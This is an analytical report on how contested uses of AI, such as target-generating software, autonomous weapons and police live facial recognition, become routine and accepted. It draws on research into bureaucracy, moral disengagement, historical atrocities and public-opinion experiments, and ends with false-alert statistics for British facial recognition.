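# How Harmful Uses of AI Become Routine and Accepted

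## What routinization is, and how it differs from acceptance

Routinization is the process by which a task that once needed a deliberate decision becomes standard procedure. Sociologists and social psychologists have used the idea to explain how organizations come to treat violent or otherwise exceptional acts as ordinary work. It now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), as when armies use software that proposes targets or police forces scan faces in the street. In both cases, a contested exception can become part of the daily job.

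The American drone program shows how killing can become routine, although people pilot the aircraft remotely and the case does not involve AI. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), recount that officials first justified the strikes as a necessary response to confirmed terrorists "at the highest level". As the killing became more routine, the standard for choosing a target fell. The journalist Ryan Devereaux argued that the country ended up spending huge resources on "a never-ending stream of nobodies". President Barack Obama said the machinery of the program "started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms on it. This evidence is testimony rather than a count of strikes, though some of it comes from the president in charge. It also describes a practice that had become routine while the president still thought it needed restraint.

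A routine is a repeated, recognizable pattern of action that several people in an organization carry out together. This definition closely follows one by the organization scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, which Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, a website for researchers, uses as its starting point. Routinization is the change that turns a task into a routine. Normalization is the change by which people stop judging a practice exceptional or wrong. An accepted practice is a use that needs no special approval each time, has standing funds and rules, and no longer counts as an exception. Routine and routinization concern how people do the work, while normalization and accepted practice concern how they judge it.

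Routinization is a change in how people work, while acceptance is a change in how they judge the work, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a police force runs live facial recognition (cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist) every Saturday under a written procedure, while residents sue to stop it. The use is routine but not yet accepted. A rare operation, on the other hand, may be accepted but not routine, because hardly anyone thinks it wrong but surgeons decide afresh each time. Acceptance can also differ between groups. The officers who use the cameras may stop seeing anything unusual in them long before the people being scanned do.

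### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), whose account of bureaucracy is reprinted in Hurst's *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (2019). Weber contrasted the modern office with older empires, whose rulers gave personal trustees a loosely defined commission for each case. The modern office has fixed duties, graded ranks, written files, trained staff and general rules. If it has legal authority over a matter, it must regulate that matter through general rules rather than a separate command for each case. The core of routinization is this shift from case-by-case commands to general rules, in which the official handling a case applies what someone else has already decided.

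Sager and Rosser (2021) stress in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber offered this as an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model against which to compare real cases, and that readers have often mistaken it for a description or a recommendation. The modern sense of "routinization" concerns tasks, but Weber used the word for the process by which a charismatic leader's personal authority settles into lasting structures, as the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry explains.

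The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann traced routinization to ordinary habit. In *Society as a Human Product* (1966), they argue that any action people repeat often becomes a pattern, which narrows a hundred possible ways of acting to one. This is mostly a relief, since it frees attention for decisions that need it. The more important change comes when the founders of a practice hand it on. The founders know they could change the practice because they remember inventing it, but their successors see it as a plain fact. In Berger and Luckmann's phrasing, "There we go again" becomes "This is how these things are done."

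Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, carried this analysis over to organizations and described three stages:

1. Habitualization. An organization makes a new arrangement to solve a particular problem and writes it into its own procedures. Few outsiders know of it, and it may last only as long as the person who runs it stays in the job.
2. Objectification. Decision makers across many organizations come to agree that the arrangement is worth having. They watch one another, and the more widely the arrangement has spread, the less weight each newcomer gives to its own assessment. "Champions", often people with a material stake, help by defining a general problem and presenting the arrangement as its solution.
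3. Sedimentation. The arrangement spreads to nearly every organization that it might suit and outlasts the people who introduced it.

Tolbert and Zucker's examples of the last stage, sedimentation, are everyday practices such as drinks service on airplanes and the office memo. They expect an arrangement to get that far only where opposition is weak, promotion continues and the arrangement is strongly linked to the results people want. Many arrangements stall at objectification and fade like fashions. Reversing a fully sedimented arrangement probably takes a major shift in its surroundings, such as a radical change in technology. The model helps to rate how far people take a practice for granted, which is close to what acceptance means, but it doesn't measure whether the practice does harm. Tolbert and Zucker developed it with management structures in mind, so applying it to target selection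 or police surveillance needs separate evidence.

Organizational routines can change from within, with no order from above. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) place the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who wrote in 1982, among the scholars who likened routines to computer programs, though Nelson and Winter also saw that routines mutate. Feldman and Pentland made that mutation central in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). They distinguish the ostensive aspect of a routine, which is the abstract pattern, from the performative aspect, which is what particular people do at a particular time and place. No two performances are quite alike, and people can alter the pattern through the way they perform it. For example, analysts short of time may start to skip a check, or a careful team may add one.

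### What routinization does in Kelman's account

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard University, studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres and torture. In *The My Lai Massacre*, which starts from American soldiers' killing of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, Kelman and Hamilton (1989) argue that hatred and sadism explain too little. They identify three processes that weaken the restraints that would normally hold people back. Authorization is approval from above that seems to relieve the person acting of moral choice. Routinization organizes the action so that the person has no occasion to raise a moral question. Dehumanization treats the victims as outside the group to whom one owes moral duties.

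In this account, routinization reduces the number of decisions people make, and so the occasions to ask whether what they are doing is right. It also focuses their attention on the details of the job rather than its meaning. Both effects occur in the work of a single person, whose job becomes a series of nearly automatic steps, and across the organization, where each office handles a small part of the task and is not expected to weigh the moral implications of the whole.

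Kelman writes in *The policy context of torture* (2005) that routinization "eliminates the opportunity to raise moral questions". Kelman and Hamilton write, more modestly, that it minimizes the occasions on which such questions may arise. The modest version is easier to defend, because a person at any step can still stop and object, even if the procedure does little to encourage it.

Routinization doesn't require anyone to change their mind. A clerk may still believe the whole enterprise is wrong and never reach a point in the day when that belief makes a difference. Routinization can therefore proceed faster than normalization, but Kelman and Hamilton describe how it can also lead to it. When several offices process papers, exchange memos and carry out their assigned tasks with care, people in each office take the others' calm as a sign that the work must be normal and legitimate.

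### A path in five steps

Together these accounts suggest a path from a first, contested use to an accepted one.

1. Authorized exception. Someone with authority permits a use for a narrow purpose, a short period or the gravest class of case. A sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, is one device for keeping the exception temporary.
2. Division into tasks. The organization splits one judgment into steps and gives them to different people. With AI, one step often falls to a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, and leaves formal approval to a person. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can then reduce the approval to a formality.
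3. Drift of standards. The working standard loosens, often with no announcement. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called one form of this the normalization of deviance: a departure from a safety standard becomes the new standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. In war the standard may be a number, such as the civilian-harm threshold, which is the number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike.
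4. Entrenchment. Staff, contracts and other systems come to depend on the use, so that removing it costs more than keeping it. Function creep, the spread of a system to purposes, places or people beyond those for which it had approval, adds to the number of people who would miss it. Weber had already observed that an office tends to live on after it has fulfilled its task.
5. Changed norms. People outside the organization come to see the use as ordinary, and courts and legislatures may rewrite the rules to fit what officials already do.

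The path is a hypothesis. The work above gives some support for each of the five steps, but none of it sets out all five in this order. Kelman and Hamilton give one reason to expect the first step to lead to others. Drawing on the psychologist Kurt Lewin, they note that forces that keep people out of a situation can reverse once they have entered it. Worry that an act may be criminal might stop someone at the start, but once they have acted, the same worry can drive them to justify the act and carry on.

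Steps can also drop out or change places. A legislature may legalize a use before any agency has tried it. Commanders may loosen a standard by open order rather than gradual drift. A use may stay entrenched for years, routine for the people who run it but still disputed everywhere else. The sequence looks smoother in hindsight than it is, because anyone who works backward from an accepted practice will always find the steps that led to it. Uses that stalled or ended are the better test of the sequence, and Tolbert and Zucker's account gives reason to expect many of them.

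*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) goes further. It applies Kelman's terms to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and treats systematic killing as unavoidable unless states ban such weapons entirely. Renic and Schwarz agree that killing with these weapons is always systematic. But showing that armies, courts or the public will come to accept the weapons requires evidence about people, not only a claim about how the weapons work.

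### Why routine is not itself the harm

Most routine is harmless, and much of it protects people. The features of Weber's office that take judgment away from officials also limit what they can do. Written files leave a record that an investigator can read years later. General rules make it more likely than government by personal favor does that like cases will be treated alike. A hierarchy gives people a regulated way to appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Kelman and Hamilton grant that a dependable and equitable social order is hard to maintain without some obligation to follow rules. Renic and Schwarz make a similar point about war, where standardized rules bind soldiers and limit the violence they may use. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the routine and unproblematic to the genocidal.

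So a first use that depends on one official's discretion is not automatically safer than the hundredth use under a written procedure. The first may have been considered more carefully but left no record. The comparison depends on whether the procedure's records and reviews affect decisions, and organization scholars disagree about how often they do. Tolbert and Zucker discuss John Meyer and Brian Rowan's (1977) argument that formal structures often serve as a display for outsiders, with rules that staff break and inspections too vague to control anything. Tolbert and Zucker doubt that this is generally the case. They point out that no one has shown how often conduct departs from formal structure, and they ask how a structure could keep its symbolic value once everyone knew that it changed nothing. For any particular use of AI, the practical questions are therefore how often a review stops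 or alters a decision and what happens to the decision afterward.

Even a review process that works may be out of reach for the person who needs it. To appeal, a person must know of the decision and the grounds for it, and be alive and free to object. Renic and Schwarz observe that a person targeted by an autonomous weapon has no way to learn how a system combined data about them to classify them as an enemy. Someone whose face a camera has matched to a watchlist is better placed, but may learn of the match only when an officer stops them.

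In this report, a use of AI is harmful when it causes serious injury to people who have not consented to it and cannot easily contest it. Serious injury includes death, bodily harm and wrongful detention. An injury to a volunteer in a medical trial falls outside the definition because the volunteer has agreed to the risk and can withdraw. The definition does not settle whether a use is justified. A strike on an enemy soldier meets every part of it, but the law of war may still permit the strike. The definition covers the uses in which the people injured have the least power to interrupt the routine, so any check has to come from the people who run it or from outsiders who can see what they do.

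## How organized violence became ordinary work

Much of what researchers know about how exceptional acts become daily work comes from studies of state violence, where trials, archives and interviews with perpetrators have let them trace how particular people changed. Massacre, genocide and torture are far graver than most uses of AI, but the comparison concerns how people who would never have proposed such acts came to carry them out as a job.

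### From My Lai to a policy of torture

In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Three years later, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley said he had followed orders. Within months of the verdict, Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, who then published as Lee Lawrence, surveyed a national sample of nearly a thousand Americans about the case. In *Assignment of Responsibility in the Case of Lt. Calley* (1972), they reported that 58 percent disapproved of putting him on trial and 34 percent approved. They also asked what people would do if superior officers ordered them to shoot everyone in a village that might be helping the enemy, including old men, women and children. Sixty-seven percent thought most people would shoot. Asked about themselves, 51 percent said they would shoot and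 33 percent said they would refuse.

Half the sample was willing to tell an interviewer that they would obey. Answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to behavior, and many who opposed the trial thought the army had made Calley a scapegoat for his superiors. Still, authorization seems to affect onlookers as well as the person ordered to shoot, so the public can tolerate a practice before it has become routine for anyone.

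Kelman and Hamilton called such acts crimes of obedience: acts that people commit in response to authority and that the wider community considers illegal or immoral. Kelman applied the idea to torture in 2005, after the exposure of American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Similar abuse had occurred in Afghanistan and at Guantánamo Bay since 2002, and senior officials had circulated memos that defined torture so narrowly that many painful techniques became permissible. (The CIA ran its own interrogation program in the same years.)

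Kelman argues that an act can be a crime of obedience without an explicit order, if the perpetrators have good reason to believe their superiors expect or at least tolerate it. They may carry it out with enthusiasm and inventiveness. He therefore asks who is responsible for what, and holds both the torturers and the officials above them to account.

His main addition to the earlier theory is a table that links three conditions in a state to the policies its officials make, and those policies to the three processes among the people who carry them out.

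| Condition | Policy | Process in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Officials perceive a threat to the state's security | They justify torture as protection of the state | Authorization |
| The state has a powerful security apparatus | They develop a professional cadre of torturers | Routinization |
| Officials define some groups as enemies | They exclude those groups from the state's protection | Dehumanization |

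Officials justify torture out of fear for the state. A modern state can reach into every part of its citizens' lives, but officials also see it as easy to disrupt because its institutions depend so closely on one another. Torturers come to share the belief that they are defending the state and that this mission matters more than their own scruples. Torture looks even more legitimate when doctors judge how much a prisoner can survive and courts want confessions.

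For the professional cadre, torture is a career. The state trains them, and they can win promotion, become expert and take pride in belonging to an elite corps. Sessions follow a fixed sequence, and the techniques and rooms have special names, often euphemistic or ironic. Kelman thinks these names serve more to express a professional culture than to hide what is happening. So routine work can call for skill and ambition as well as attention to detail.

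Torture has long been used on people regarded as outsiders. Roman courts at first allowed torture only of slaves and foreigners. When the researcher Wolfgang Heinz interviewed "masters of torture" in Latin America, he found that once the torturers had identified guerrillas as Communists, they saw them as foreign agents who had in effect lost their nationality. Torture increased after guerrillas began to kill officers and their families.

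The table organizes known cases but doesn't test the theory, because Kelman does not compare states that met all three conditions and tortured with states that met them and did not torture. The table is useful because it connects what happens in an interrogation room to decisions that officials made elsewhere. An investigator who studies only the last person in the chain will miss most of the explanation.

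### Dividing the work and training the workers

The historian Raul Hilberg traced such connections across a whole state in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961). German officials first defined who counted as a Jew, then seized Jews' property, concentrated them in ghettos and finally killed them. No single agency ran the process, and it had no budget of its own. Each office extended work it already did. Civil servants drafted the definitions, finance offices handled the property and railway staff scheduled the trains. The state railway billed the SS for the deportees as passengers, charging a group rate for large transports and half fare for young children.

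A timetable clerk could do this job well while thinking only about trains. But Hilberg thought the process depended less on laws and commands than on officials' shared understanding of what the regime wanted, which they often acted on before an order arrived.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies a unit that killed at close range, Reserve Police Battalion 101. Its roughly 500 men were mostly middle-aged Germans, many from working-class Hamburg. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and to shoot the women, children and elderly. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men stepped forward. Others hid, or asked for release once the shooting had begun, and Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of those assigned to shoot avoided it or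 stopped. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people. Many of them were badly shaken that night.

Their superiors then reorganized the work. At Łomazy that August, auxiliaries the Germans had recruited from Soviet territory did much of the shooting, while most of the policemen rounded up and guarded the victims. No officer repeated Trapp's offer, and Browning suggests that the men found the killing easier partly because they no longer had to decide whether to take part. Much of the battalion's later work consisted of clearing ghettos and forcing people onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp, where others killed them out of the policemen's sight. In all, the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting 45,000.

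This sequence is useful evidence because the men showed distress before the labor was divided and found it easier to take part afterward. It is less clear how much of the change was due to the division itself, because the men were also getting used to killing, and some came to enjoy it. Browning relied mainly on statements that the men gave to German prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had strong reason to play down any hatred of Jews.

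*The Official Torturer* (1988) describes how an organization can prepare people for violence in advance. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros interviewed former conscripts whom the Greek military police had trained as torturers under the dictatorship of 1967 to 1974. Instructors beat and insulted recruits from their arrival and made them obey pointless orders, but also told them that they belonged to an elite. They exposed recruits to prisoners gradually. A recruit might first carry food to the cells, then stand guard while others tortured a prisoner, then join a group beating, and only later torture someone himself. Each task differed only a little from the last, so he never had to decide on any single day to become a torturer. Haritos-Fatouros interviewed only a small number of men and had no comparison group of conscripts who resisted the same training.

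### How people switch off their own objections

The psychologist Albert Bandura approached the problem from inside the individual. People normally restrain themselves, argues Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, because they expect to condemn themselves if they break their own standards. That restraint works only when something activates it, and people can disengage it at four points without changing their standards:

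1. The act. People give it a moral purpose, describe it in harmless language or compare it with something worse. Bandura calls these mechanisms moral justification, euphemistic labeling and advantageous comparison.
2. Their own part in it. They attribute the decision to an authority (displacement of responsibility) or share it among so many people that nobody feels responsible (diffusion).
3. The consequences. They ignore or minimize the harm, or refuse to believe the evidence of it.
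4. The victim. They deny the victim human qualities or blame the victim for what is happening.

There is good experimental evidence for several of these mechanisms. In a 1975 study by Edward Diener and colleagues, adults were much more aggressive toward another person when the experimenters gave the assault a sanitized, sporting label. This seems to conflict with Kelman's view of torturers' slang, though a name can both express a professional culture and make the work easier. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and the volunteers obeyed less as the victim's pain became more evident.

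People find it easier to cause harm at a distance, and they are especially comfortable in the middle of a chain of command. Bandura (1990) reports in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism* that Kilham and Mann found in 1974 that people who passed on destructive commands were much more obedient than people who had to carry them out and face the results. Bandura's discussion of the division of labor follows Kelman.

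These experiments were short and used volunteers. They show that each mechanism can weaken restraint for an hour, but not that it can sustain a killing program for years. Bandura doesn't regard functionaries as mindless. He distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. In his view, the most effective functionaries feel a strong duty and almost no accountability, and their sense of duty has roots in ideology.

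### The objection from ideology and initiative

The philosopher Hannah Arendt did much to establish the idea that dull procedure can take the place of motive. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organized the deportation of Jews across Europe, and described a man whose chief failing was an inability to think about what he was doing. She called this the banality of evil. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman generalized the point in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), arguing that modern bureaucracy distances people from the results of their work and judges that work by technical standards, so that moral concern disappears.

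Later research on Eichmann undermined Arendt's best-known example. David Cesarani's biography, *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), portrays a man who came to embrace the Nazi project and pursued it with initiative. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on transcripts and notes from his years in hiding in Argentina, where in 1957 he told fellow Nazis he regretted that they had not killed all the Jews of Europe. At the trial Arendt attended, Eichmann presented himself as a minor official, in large part as a defense strategy.

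*Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), by Daniel Goldhagen, similarly challenged Browning. Goldhagen used many of the same police records but concluded that the men killed because of a murderous antisemitism already common among Germans.

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) makes the broadest and most careful version of the objection, covering mass killings well beyond the Holocaust. "Situationist" theories explain these killings by social pressures such as bureaucratic routine, orders and peer pressure. He accepts that these pressures are real but argues that they cannot be enough on their own, because most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing. Coercion does not complete the explanation, because only a small minority of perpetrators seem to have killed reluctantly under threat of death, and somebody at the top still had to decide that killing was right. Strategy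 does not complete it either. Massacres of Maya communities in Guatemala, for example, drove many survivors to join the guerrillas the army was fighting.

Leader Maynard argues that the ideas that matter most in mass killing are extreme forms of ordinary beliefs about security and war, not the utopian dreams of fanatics. The "hardliners" who hold them present civilians as dangerous, guilty and alien. They praise violence against these civilians as tough and dutiful, promise great benefits from it and insist that no alternative exists. Mass killing becomes a serious possibility when hardliners dominate a government during a crisis. Otherwise, leaders almost always choose something less extreme.

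This refutes the claim that procedure alone can produce atrocity, but Kelman never quite made that claim. His torturers believe in a mission, and the justification in the first row of his table resembles the security arguments that Leader Maynard describes. Procedure does not explain who begins a policy or why officials choose particular victims, but it does help explain how, once committed people had begun a policy, large numbers of others could come to take part in it. These included Browning's policemen, who had been badly shaken by their first massacre, and Hilberg's railway staff, who may never have thought about the passengers. For contested uses of technology, the reasons officials give at the outset therefore deserve as much attention as the office routines that follow.

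The place of dehumanization in this sequence is less certain than Kelman's scheme suggests. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, notes that few researchers had tested the link between the two with quantitative evidence. Its linguistic analysis found that propagandists increasingly denied Jews the capacity for human feeling in the years before the Holocaust, as the theory predicts. After the killing began, however, they portrayed Jews as more capable of planning and acting, which fits the image of a cunning enemy better than that of an object.

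Dehumanization can also follow violence. According to *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups*, the sociologist Aliza Luft found that taking part in violence during the 1994 Rwandan genocide made perpetrators more inclined to dehumanize Tutsis. If so, a violent program might begin with authorization and routine, and the people carrying it out might develop contempt for its victims as they do so.

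### Do the three processes carry over to machines?

Kelman wrote about people who took orders from other people. Renic and Schwarz argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons intensify all three of his processes, and that this harms the people who kill as well as those they target.

Renic and Schwarz argue that with an autonomous weapon, authorization comes less from a superior officer than from the machine's apparent neutrality and superiority, whatever the user's rank. Operators rarely understand how the system reached its result and may have only seconds to object, so they defer to it.

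Violence also becomes routine for people who never see a battlefield. Some design the system, others write its code or set its parameters, and the operator attends to one narrow function. Renic and Schwarz put most weight on cases where it is unclear who someone is. That uncertainty gives a soldier a chance to reconsider, and a system that turns it into a score removes that chance.

Autonomous weapons that use image classifiers make dehumanization part of the method of killing. Developers train a classifier on labeled examples, and it assigns each new image to a category with some degree of confidence. The system processes a person as data that resemble a pattern, perhaps for reasons unrelated to anything the person did or intended. Renic and Schwarz compare this with the American war in Vietnam, where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's reliance on numbers made the enemy "body count" a measure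 of success. That gave soldiers an incentive to treat any Vietnamese person in ordinary local clothes as an enemy. Renic and Schwarz say explicitly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

This argument is strongest on routinization, where the resemblance to Kelman's cases is close. The claim about authorization rests on an analogy, because a person who trusts a machine's accuracy may not have given up responsibility the way a soldier under orders does. For example, someone may accept a calculator's total and still feel responsible for the bill.

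*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), by the Turkish legal scholar Gökhan Güneysu, extends the argument from single decisions to the character of an army. His main concern is moral deskilling, the loss of ethical judgment through lack of practice. Drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, he treats military virtue as a habit that soldiers acquire by dealing with morally difficult situations. If machines handle those situations instead, he argues, experienced soldiers will lose the habit and recruits will never form it. He predicts that soldiers will come to see a system with a run of successes as something like a seasoned veteran and will treat its suggestions as orders. He therefore doubts that "meaningful human control", a safeguard many governments favor, would be more than a formality.

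Some critics call Vallor's account speculative, and others argue that soldiers who work with AI will be "differently skilled" rather than less skilled. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, including nursing, and he sees no reason why armies would be different. His own evidence comes from American drone strikes on people whose behavior matched a pattern and from Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used target-generating software such as Lavender.

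Neither of Güneysu's cases involves a fully autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets, and he does not measure soldiers' moral judgment before and after the technology was introduced in either case. He cites Israeli soldiers' mockery of the dead as a sign of deskilling, but he also describes a military culture and a political climate that could have produced it without any software. He acknowledges that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization in Gaza is due to AI.

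In 2023, Kevin Jon Heller raised a more basic challenge from international law. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show how badly bias, exhaustion and emotion distort judgment in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war better than human soldiers ever have. He also rejects the idea that the machine takes over the decision to kill, because it only applies targeting rules that people chose before switching it on.

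The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that autonomous weapons, by reducing casualties, would make it easier for democratic states to go to war. He thinks critics understate this effect, since fewer civilian deaths would make going to war easier still. But he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

His point about rules is right, but it does not solve the problem of routinization. When people decide in advance what kinds of person or object a weapon will attack, they make one decision for many cases they will never see. Weber saw this shift in the modern office. How carefully people made the rule, and whether anyone can stop it from being applied to a case it fits badly, therefore matter more than whether a machine can be said to decide.

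In a related 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic agree with Heller that humans in war are deeply flawed and that nobody should treat a machine as a moral agent. But they deny that programming a system, when nobody can know its particular targets in advance, is the same as judging a target in the moment. They also accuse him of comparing real soldiers with ideal machines. One of his accuracy figures for object recognition, 94.78 percent, comes from a company's own material, and another, for detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They add that human approval, where it remains, can itself become mechanical.

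Schwarz and Renic's doubts about computer vision describe the systems of early 2025, and better systems could resolve many of them. Their claim that killing calls for a person who understands what a death means would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Heller objects to that claim because it would forbid a weapon that saved civilian lives. Kelman's theory cannot settle this dispute because it predicts when people's restraint will weaken, and a perfectly lawful machine might do less harm than unrestrained soldiers while still weakening the restraint of the people who run it.

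*A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization's Construct Validity* reports on 503 Ukrainian combatants who had used lethal force. Those who experienced themselves as emotionless instruments were more likely to report a single-minded focus on killing and a desire to commit war crimes. Renic and Schwarz fear something similar for operators. But the survey measured the combatants' state of mind and their desires at the same time, so it can't show which came first. It also didn't test whether autonomous weapons produce that state of mind.

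### Does technology make the public more willing to accept killing?

Kelman's processes concern the people who carry out violence, but a harmful use of AI becomes accepted only if people outside the organization tolerate it too. Dehumanization can affect these outsiders as well. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* combines existing studies covering 128,022 people, surveys of another 3,773 across four violent conflicts, and an experiment with 753 Americans. The results show that dehumanizing a group is distinct from disliking it, that dehumanization predicts support for violence especially strongly, and that it can cause such support.

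The political scientist Paul Lushenko (2025) notes in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* that scholars and campaigners often assert that technology has this effect without having tested it. He and his coauthors designed an experiment to test the claim with a representative sample of Americans and a second sample of Israelis, whose country was at war. The survey presents the target of a drone strike in either words or pictures, and varies whether a human operator or a machine has authority over the strike. Words can liken a target to an animal, which dehumanizes through contempt and disgust, while images can reduce a target to an object or a data point, which dehumanizes through indifference. Lushenko expected the images to have the stronger effect.

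The result of the American experiment was still unknown as of June 2026, when the abstract for a conference talk, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), described the design but gave no findings.

Lushenko's earlier work offers an indirect answer. *Do Racial Biases Shape Americans’ Support for Drone Strikes*, from the Modern War Institute, describes an experiment he ran with Keith Carter and Srinjoy Bose in February 2023. They showed each American participant one of four drone images of a hypothetical strike. Three images showed the target with brown, black or white skin, and the fourth imitated an infrared view that hid skin color. The scenario set the strike in Estonia, Peru or South Africa, or named no country. Participants then rated their support for the strike on a five-point scale.

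Neither the target's skin color nor the country made a significant difference. Support was highest among participants who were told neither, while those who were given the details largely disapproved. People with higher racial resentment supported strikes more, regardless of the target's skin color. Lushenko reports that in a second study, which varied the target's sex, gender role and race, support was also highest in the group that received no such details.

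He takes this as a sign that people support a strike more readily when they know less about the target. That would matter for any system that presents people as marks on a screen. But part of the result has a simpler explanation. The United States was not fighting in Estonia, Peru or South Africa, and participants who weren't given a country's name could imagine a strike in a familiar war zone. The experiment also compared different pictures of a target in strikes controlled by humans, so it doesn't show whether putting a machine in command would change opinion.

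Research on autonomous weapons suggests that the public cares more about mistakes than about who the enemy is. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* summarizes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Opposition that rests on a fear of errors could weaken if armies persuade the public that errors have become rare, even if nobody's view of the people targeted has changed.

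## How a trial becomes permanent: police facial recognition

In August 2016, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, tried live facial recognition on crowds at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival. In January 2026, it used the technology 21 times, mostly on shopping streets and outside stations. Between those dates, British police went through several trials, a defeat in court and a pause, and Parliament passed no law about facial recognition. A pilot with fixed cameras that was under way that January became regular practice as soon as it ended in March.

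### Why end dates fail

New police and security powers are often meant to be temporary. A pilot should end when the test is over, an emergency power when the danger has passed, and a measure for a big event when the event ends.

These limits fail for ordinary reasons. An agency has to buy equipment and train people before a pilot can start, so stopping at the end looks like a waste of money. The agency that wants the equipment usually also counts the results and picks which ones to announce. Somebody also has to propose and defend a decision to stop, while the pilot can usually continue without one.

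The economic historian Robert Higgs described a larger version of this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), his study of the American government's power over the economy. The government takes on new powers in a war or depression and afterward gives up only some of them, so each crisis leaves the state bigger than it would otherwise have been. This is called the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns only one way. Higgs explains it partly by the staff and beneficiaries that crisis agencies acquire, who defend the agencies, and partly by people objecting less to a new power once they have lived under it.

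The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) because they saw no mechanism that would let powers grow in a crisis and then keep them from shrinking. If this happened regularly, legislators and judges would expect it and resist the first step. American governments have also dropped many wartime measures, such as the internment of Japanese Americans. And a measure may outlive its crisis because it proved useful in ordinary times.

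That last argument is hard to answer, because a power can survive whether it is good and nobody wants to remove it or bad and nobody can. To tell which is the case, one has to look at the decision to renew it and ask whether a bad result could have changed that decision.

A sunset clause forces such a moment, because the power lapses unless lawmakers renew it. These clauses have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent, as Higgs would expect, but the other two lapsed in March 2020 when lawmakers failed to agree on another renewal. Britain never passed a statute on live facial recognition, so its use there never had a sunset clause.

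### How a match works

The software finds each face in the video and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares the template with those of people on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. If a score reaches the threshold the police set, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system deletes the image, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office.

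Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer strangers by mistake but miss more of the people the police want. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software with money from the Home Office, the interior ministry. Counter Terror Business reported in *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* that, with the threshold at 0.6, the software recognized 89 percent of the people it should have and wrongly matched 0.017 percent of the others, or about one in 6,000. On the street, police can count the false alerts but not the misses, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past.

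The false alert rate varies greatly with the denominator used. The table uses POST's figures for the Metropolitan Police (the Met), the Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) on live facial recognition (LFR), and McKay's *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (2026).

| Use | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False, as share of faces | False, as share of alerts |
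|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2026 | about 293,000 | 221 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Railway stations, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The railway cameras wrongly flagged a slightly smaller share of the faces they scanned than the Met's did, but every alert they produced was wrong. The share of faces wrongly flagged indicates how likely a passer-by is to be misidentified. Officers deciding how far to trust an alert need the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

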